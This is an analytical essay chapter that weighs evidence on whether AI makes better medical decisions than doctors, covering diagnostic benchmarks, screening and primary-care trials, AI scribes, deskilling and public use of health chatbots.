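Musk's first premise, that machines will make better medical decisions than the best doctors, is the easiest of the four to test with the AI of 2026. AI already beats general doctors by a wide margin at diagnosing difficult written cases. But its lead seems to shrink as tests get closer to everyday practice, and there is little evidence about how it compares with specialists.

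Microsoft researchers published some of the most impressive results in the journal Science on 22 October 2026. Their system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). General doctors who could look things up diagnosed 36.1 per cent correctly. On 325 more typical cases from emergency department records, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), is close to Musk's wording, although the system only diagnoses.

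MAI-DxO is a set of procedures that makes a language model work through a case in stages, and it can run on models from several companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report, which attributes much of the system's accuracy to the underlying models. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.

### How the case test works

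Many earlier case tests gave the model all the information at once, including symptoms, scans and laboratory results. They left out a large part of diagnosis, which is deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a test that includes this part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used the same 304 journal cases.

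Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases only what the player asks for. Players have to name a specific test, because vague requests such as "blood work" are refused. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, since replying "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Doctors checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

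Another language model then compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

Microsoft also counted costs, with $300 for each round of questions (the assumed price of a doctor's visit) and a price for each test based on one American health system's list. Without these costs, a system could do well by ordering every available test.

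MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks tests that would tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would add little, and "Dr. Checklist" checks for inconsistencies.

This arrangement helped with a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal who had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model alone raised antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for a total of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. In a similar case from the 2026 paper, described in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), GPT-5 alone missed scurvy in a patient with bleeding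 gums. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's past stomach surgery and lack of fruit.

The 2025 results were as follows.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| General doctors, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

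Running the model cost about 15 cents a case, so nearly all the money went on visits and tests. That is encouraging for Musk's third premise, that care will become very cheap, though a village clinic may not have a brain scanner.

The hand sanitiser case also shows how the simulation is easier than real medicine. The Gatekeeper had the case file and gave accurate answers. A real patient who had been drinking sanitiser might well deny it, but a good doctor may notice the smell or a relative's expression.

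### How much did the doctors' handicap matter?

The 21 doctors in the 2025 study had a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. This was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors normally can look things up, so the restriction made the AI's advantage look larger. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that MAI-DxO was correct more than four times as often as experienced physicians.

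In the 2026 study, doctors scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online sources, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References therefore closed about 14 points of the 61-point gap between unaided doctors and the AI, or a little under a quarter of it. The AI's score had hardly changed since 2025, but it was now "more than twice" the doctors' score, in the words of Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

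Google researchers had found something similar with 302 cases from the same journal (McDuff and colleagues, 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*). They asked doctors to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each case. The doctors' lists included the right one in 36 per cent of cases without help and 44 per cent when they could search. Lists from Google's model, working alone, included it in 59 per cent.

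The remaining gap is large, but not all of it comes from AI's skill. A family doctor who saw one of these patients would usually refer them to a specialist, and neither of Microsoft's studies included specialists. The doctors in 2025 also spent an average of only 12 minutes on each case, and no patient's life depended on the answer. Some of the gap comes from having generalists diagnose, alone and quickly, cases they would normally refer, but we can't tell from the studies how much.

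The fair comparison for AI depends on the patient. Someone in a region with no specialists may have only an unaided generalist as the alternative, or not even that. But a comparison with unaided generalists is irrelevant to whether AI can give people better care than Musk gets.

### From written cases to patients

Published cases are tidier than hospital records because an editor has removed most of the irrelevant details. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared AI with doctors on several kinds of written case and on real emergency records. *Science* published the study in April 2026. The emergency part used the charts of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, according to M3 Global Research. The team gave OpenAI's o1-preview model and two experienced doctors the information available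 at three points between triage (deciding how urgently each patient needed care) and admission, as Michigan Public reports in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

At triage, when the least information was available, the model gave a correct or very close diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases and the better of the two doctors did so in 55 per cent, a difference of about nine of the 76 patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also reports these percentages. By the time of admission, the model scored about 82 per cent and the doctors 70 and 79 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance.

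The Public's Radio headline *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* is misleading, because the two doctors specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Like the model, they worked only from the records and were not treating the patients. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether something could kill the patient in the next few hours, and they can do that well without naming the final diagnosis. Still, the test is better evidence than a set of puzzle cases from journals, because nobody chose these patients for being instructive.

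None of this tests whether an AI system can get the facts out of a patient, which Google designed its AMIE system (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to do. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes a test in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios and chatted by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several measures of empathy. But doctors rarely meet new patients by text chat, where typing quickly and at length is an advantage.

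Google and Beth Israel Deaconess then tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults chatted with it in the days before a primary care appointment, while a human supervisor watched for safety problems and never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors who didn't know whether they were looking at AMIE's work or the doctors' rated the diagnoses and treatment plans similar in overall quality, though the doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money.

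That is a good result for a system that couldn't examine anyone. But the doctors had seen AMIE's summary before they met the patient, so the two were not tested independently.

Across these studies, AI leads doctors by 47 points on journal puzzles, 33 on typical emergency cases, about 12 on the Boston records at triage, and not at all in the clinic. The models differed and some were old, so this is not a precise trend, but we should expect AI's lead to shrink as cases become more routine. Generalists do worst on diseases they may never have seen, where a model trained on text about all of them has its biggest advantage, and much better on the complaints they treat every week.

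Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with those of doctors. Microsoft has not said when the study will start. The same hospital supplied the emergency records for Microsoft's test. A lot of the evidence therefore comes from one wealthy teaching hospital in Boston, whose patients and records may not be typical of the United States, let alone the rest of the world.

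### Bad advice and confident guesses

A correct diagnosis is only part of a good medical decision, because someone still has to choose the treatment.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Haredasht and colleagues tested the advice of 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. They used 1,100 tasks based on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists, in ten fields of medicine. Experts had rated how much 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would help or harm. Following the worst performer's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6 per cent of cases.

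More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. For example, a model's answer might correctly identify a possible blood clot but leave out that the patient needs a scan today. A test that marks only the diagnosis would not detect this, and the patient might not notice either, because incomplete advice can still read well.

The 24.6 per cent is a maximum, and the tools made for clinicians did better than the general models. Combining several general models also made their advice safer. So a patient's risk depends heavily on which system they use, and most patients have no good way to judge the systems. The study also does not show that doctors are safer. In an earlier version, with 100 cases and 31 models, the best models gave safer advice than generalist doctors.

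Models also differ in how often they admit ignorance. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts this share at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

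These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent would mean about 12 wrong answers and 8 admissions of ignorance. The questions were not specifically medical, and a model may behave differently when it can order tests. But knowing when to say "I'm not sure, see a specialist" is a large part of a family doctor's skill. The low figures for Google's models suggest that confident guessing can be fixed.

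### Why hard cases say little about healthy people

Microsoft's 304 journal cases included no patients who were healthy or had harmless symptoms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, cases where the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. False positives matter a great deal in everyday practice, where most headaches are not signs of a serious illness.

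Suppose a test for a disease has 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95 of every 100 people who have the disease, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 95 of every 100 people who don't. A health service uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The test finds 95 of them and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 people without the disease, or 5 per cent. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 people who test positive have the disease.

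Now suppose doctors use the same test on 10,000 hospital patients, half of whom have the disease. It correctly flags 4,750 people and wrongly flags 250, so 95 per cent of the people it flags are ill. This share differs from the earlier one only because a different group took the test.

The journal cases are an extreme version of the second group, because every patient in them has something unusual. An AI system that was too quick to suspect rare diseases could do very well on these cases. But if everyone consulted it about every ache, it could send millions of healthy people for scans and biopsies.

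A second, different test can remove many of the false alarms, and an AI system with data on how common each disease is can take that into account. MAI-DxO also flags low-value tests, which may help. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are a better guide than the journal cases, but people who have gone to hospital are still much more likely to be seriously ill than people asking about a headache at home.

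### Studies of old models

AI companies release new models while researchers recruit doctors, get permission to use patient records, grade the answers and publish the results. The study of o1-preview by Brodeur and colleagues appeared in Science about 19 months after OpenAI released the model in September 2024. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly. The developers of both models have since replaced them. Even Microsoft's 2026 paper tested a model a generation behind OpenAI's newest.

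Models can improve a lot in one generation. On Microsoft's test, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier. Most published studies tested older models, so they probably understate what the models of December 2026 can do. If a two-year-old model matched doctors in a study, the current one would probably do better.

This argument has limits. The standard version of MAI-DxO scored 81.9 per cent with o3 in 2025, and the 2026 system scored 83.2 per cent even though newer models were available. The two versions of the test may not be quite comparable, but there may also be little left to gain on these cases. The delay also means that hospitals usually have to choose between a model that researchers have studied and a newer one that is probably better but may have faults nobody has found yet.

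### Average doctors, the best doctors and a billionaire's team

The evidence that AI can match or beat an average general doctor at diagnosis is strong for written cases and encouraging for real patients. AI diagnosis could be a great improvement for the billions of people who see a generalist or no doctor at all, if the rest of their care improved too.

There is less evidence about the best doctors. The best of the 21 doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study got 41 per cent of the cases right, which was worse than GPT-4o, but that doctor was a generalist working without references. *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu et al., 2024) compared AMIE with cancer doctors on 50 invented breast cancer cases. AMIE did better than trainees but worse than experienced oncologists. A model from late 2026 might well reverse that result, and I am not confident that specialists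 will keep their lead on written cases.

Microsoft's test cannot show that AI diagnoses better than the kind of team a billionaire can assemble, because such teams supplied the correct answers. The hospitals that treated these 304 patients eventually reached the published diagnoses, often with several specialists and many tests. They therefore score 100 per cent by definition, while MAI-DxO got about one case in six wrong. This comparison favours the hospitals, because a journal is unlikely to publish a case that nobody solved, and the hospitals may have taken weeks over cases that the AI finished quickly. A fair test would give both sides the same new patients and later check which diagnoses proved correct.

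Musk's doctors can also use these models. His care in 2026 may already combine the best specialists with the best available AI, so an AI system that outperformed the specialists alone would not necessarily give a villager better medical decisions than Musk gets.

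## Do patients do better when doctors use AI?

Doctors who use AI find more breast cancers and make fewer mistakes, as far as reviewers can tell from their notes. There is much less evidence that their patients live longer or recover more often. Some researchers looked for such a benefit and found none, while others have not measured it yet.

A correct answer from an AI system helps a patient only if the doctor takes the advice, the treatment changes, and the new treatment works better than the old one. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in Nairobi, Kenya, where most of this happened. A clinician called Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sign that an infant might have a heart defect. She credited an AI tool that double-checks her work, and said that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started him on medication. The AI's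 correct advice would not have helped the child if Njeri had dismissed it or the family had been unable to see a specialist.

Many correct warnings from AI systems don't change what happens to the patient. Suppose a system gives 100 correct warnings and doctors act on 60. If nine in ten of those 60 patients would have recovered anyway, the 100 warnings help six people.

### Breast screening in Sweden

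The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's public screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first assessed how suspicious the X-rays looked. One radiologist then read the less suspicious ones and two read the most suspicious, with the AI marking places to check. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

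Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel reports later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or about one extra cancer found for every 700 women. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

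So the AI was useful and the radiologists acted on it. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and finding them means unnecessary surgery. The panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding, because they were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

A better test is to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer of them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Lancet, January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. That is 12 per cent lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers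 set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they did, but they did not show that it was better.

Some results hint that it may be. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres (38 against 48), though the team didn't test these differences statistically. But radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, and only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have appeared. The published results don't show how many belong to each group. They also don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to count.

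MASAI supports Musk's argument. The case tests mostly compared AI with generalists, but MASAI compared AI-supported reading with two specialists reading every image, and the AI-supported group did at least as well. AI also cut the radiologists' reading by nearly half, which is relevant to his complaint that good doctors are scarce.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Njeri's AI tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. If AI can make up for a shortage of doctors, it should help Penda's patients.

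AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can choose not to act on it.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

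These are large gains for a cheap tool, but the same figures imply that the reviewers still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. The reviewers also saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that much of the benefit depended on getting clinicians to act on the tool's alerts. At first, those with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. The share was about the same for colleagues without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not show them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians with the tool, and told each of them how they ranked. Their share fell to 20 per cent, while the other group's stayed at about 40. Treatment errors were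 4 per cent lower with the tool in the first month, a difference small enough to be chance, and 13 per cent lower after that. Penda had also made the tool faster and reduced needless alerts, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement, but the underlying model was the same throughout.

Penda also phoned patients after eight days. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60 per cent of patients did not respond.

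The next study was a randomised trial designed around patients' health. Three of Penda's staff co-wrote both studies. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI, which had given Penda free computing, had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by something like a missed diagnosis.

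Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. But some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The range of uncertainty was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

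The trial did not rule out a benefit. The team had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible and would matter across the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year.

An expert panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better, but patients' health did not clearly improve, partly because clinicians often did not follow the advice. The panel judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 per cent of them fully and 57 per cent partly, and disregarded the rest. In this trial, clinicians got no extra incentives to use the tool, because the team wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

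Another reason is that most of these patients would have been fine anyway. The most common complaints were fevers and infections, and 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure without AI. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so a worse clinic might have more to gain, though a rural clinic without computers could not use the tool.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial appeared, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that would not help much if clinicians ignored it. Clinicians were also there to catch bad advice, and 4 per cent of the sampled alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Musk could argue for removing clinicians because they ignore the AI's advice, but that would also remove this safeguard.

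The trial offers some support for his expectation that care will become cheap. Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

### Has AI prevented deaths?

Neither the 2026 MASAI paper nor the Penda trial showed fewer deaths with AI, but this tells us very little about whether AI prevents deaths. The MASAI paper did not report deaths. In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital. A trial of that size would very probably have missed a one-fifth reduction in these events. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

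At least one earlier trial did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in Taiwan that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 hospital patients, 3.6 per cent of those whose doctors got the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, so other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the figure.

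The Taiwanese patients were much more likely to die than someone with a cough in Nairobi, so the AI could prevent more deaths and a difference in deaths was easier to detect. Doctors could also still treat the patients the AI warned them about. We should expect the clearest benefits in settings like this, where the danger is high and a quick response makes a difference. In ordinary primary care, AI could do some good for years before a trial was large enough to detect it.

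### AI that takes notes

Many doctors use AI for paperwork instead of diagnosis. AI scribes record the conversation with the patient and draft a note for the doctor to correct. They could help patients by giving doctors more time or making them less tired.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant amount. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note took 41 seconds less than before with Nabla and 18 seconds less in the comparison group. That 23-second difference comes to less than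 eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. But the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular users may save more.

Both scribes seemed to reduce burnout a little. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained errors that mattered medically, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks and found a larger saving of about 22 minutes a day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they were also less exhausted, though their sense of professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) describes a bigger but non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those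 who adopted scribes spent 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and fitted in about one extra visit every two weeks.

Half a visit a week is worth having, though it will not end the shortage of doctors, and a less exhausted doctor may make fewer mistakes. These studies measured doctors' time and well-being, not patients' health. The UCLA team left the effects on the quality and cost of care to later research. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a trial registry entry, lists a follow-up at UCLA as completed, but patients can have a good experience without their health improving.

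### Do doctors lose their skill?

If doctors come to rely on AI, they may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 44 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. But the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against using AI, because it is very uncertain whether finding these extra growths prevents cancers or deaths.

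*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days but not others. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to wait for the AI to point things out, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

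Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The workload certainly changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. The patients may have been different, and busier doctors may have rushed. Zhou points out that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

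Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in patients or workload would also explain why both figures from the second period were low. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

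In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, which need not be harmful if they also practise regularly with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, takes the more hopeful view that doctors learn from the AI. There was some sign of this in Nairobi too. Among clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits in which its first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, so they seemed to be avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

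The Polish result justifies running a proper trial, but it is a weak reason to keep AI out of colonoscopy. If Musk is right that machines will soon do all of this better on their own, doctors' loss of skill will matter little. Until then, hospitals are relying on doctors to notice when the AI is wrong, which doctors who have stopped looking carefully will do badly.

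## What happens when people consult AI without a doctor?

A chatbot is the nearest thing to Musk's promise in 2026 for someone who can't see a doctor. In a large randomised study, people who used chatbots for medical advice did no better than people who mostly searched the web. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones recognise most emergencies in written tests. It is less clear whether the newer models make people healthier, and that probably depends on what they would have done without a chatbot.

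### Who asks, and what they share

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found in June 2026 that 29 per cent of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

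Most people who consult AI about their health still see doctors. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* describes an earlier KFF poll in which 80 per cent of adults had asked a doctor or other professional about health in the past year and 32 per cent had asked AI. Forty per cent of people without insurance had asked AI, compared with 31 per cent of people with it. Musk's promise would matter most to people who use AI because they can't afford or get access to care. PhillyVoice reports that when Gallup asked people why they used AI for health advice, 14 per cent said they couldn't afford a doctor's visit and 16 per cent said they couldn't get access to a provider.

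OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to a small group in January and began opening it to all American adults on 23 July. Users can connect data from Apple's health app and records from many US hospitals. ChatGPT can then compare a new blood test with earlier ones, or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. By default it asks permission before using the records. OpenAI says it does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its models or target advertising. If a user disconnects a source, the company deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in a conversation stays until the user deletes the conversation. Anthropic and Amazon also launched tools in January that can draw on a person's medical records.

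### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each.

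Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own. They then chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

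When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right option 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right option less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The comparison group chose the right option about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76 per cent higher.

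The models' own score of 56.3 per cent is also low, so participants would often have gone to the wrong place even if they had copied the models' answers exactly.

### Where the conversations failed

The models did worse in conversation because they often lacked information. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they had the whole scenario. The drop between the conversations and the participants' final answers was larger. Participants named a relevant condition in those answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one in conversation.

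The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of their suggestions were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 per cent were right, so participants did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In an interview for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean points out that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

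Two participants given the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It recommended that the other lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms are alarming even without it, and a follow-up question could have established how the headache began.

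The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about tests like Microsoft's, in which a language model answers for the patient.

The study is limited because its participants were acting, for £2.25 each, and its models are all more than two years old. Someone in real pain might ask more questions or be too frightened to think clearly. Google's AMIE, which questions patients much as a doctor would, did well with real patients in Boston, so chatbots can probably learn to ask for the information they need. Connected medical records may help too, though they won't include a headache that started an hour ago. Getting people to pick out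 the right suggestion may be harder, unless chatbots become accurate enough to make fewer suggestions.

### Does ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began two days after ChatGPT Health's January launch. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle such as poor insurance, or adding a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was.

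In 33 of 64 responses to the emergencies, or 52 per cent, ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the doctors thought they should go to an emergency department immediately. It also told 65 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home to seek care they didn't need, usually a routine appointment.

The 52 per cent figure comes from 64 responses covering only two conditions, so it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The team separately tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, and none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses understated the urgency.

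OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

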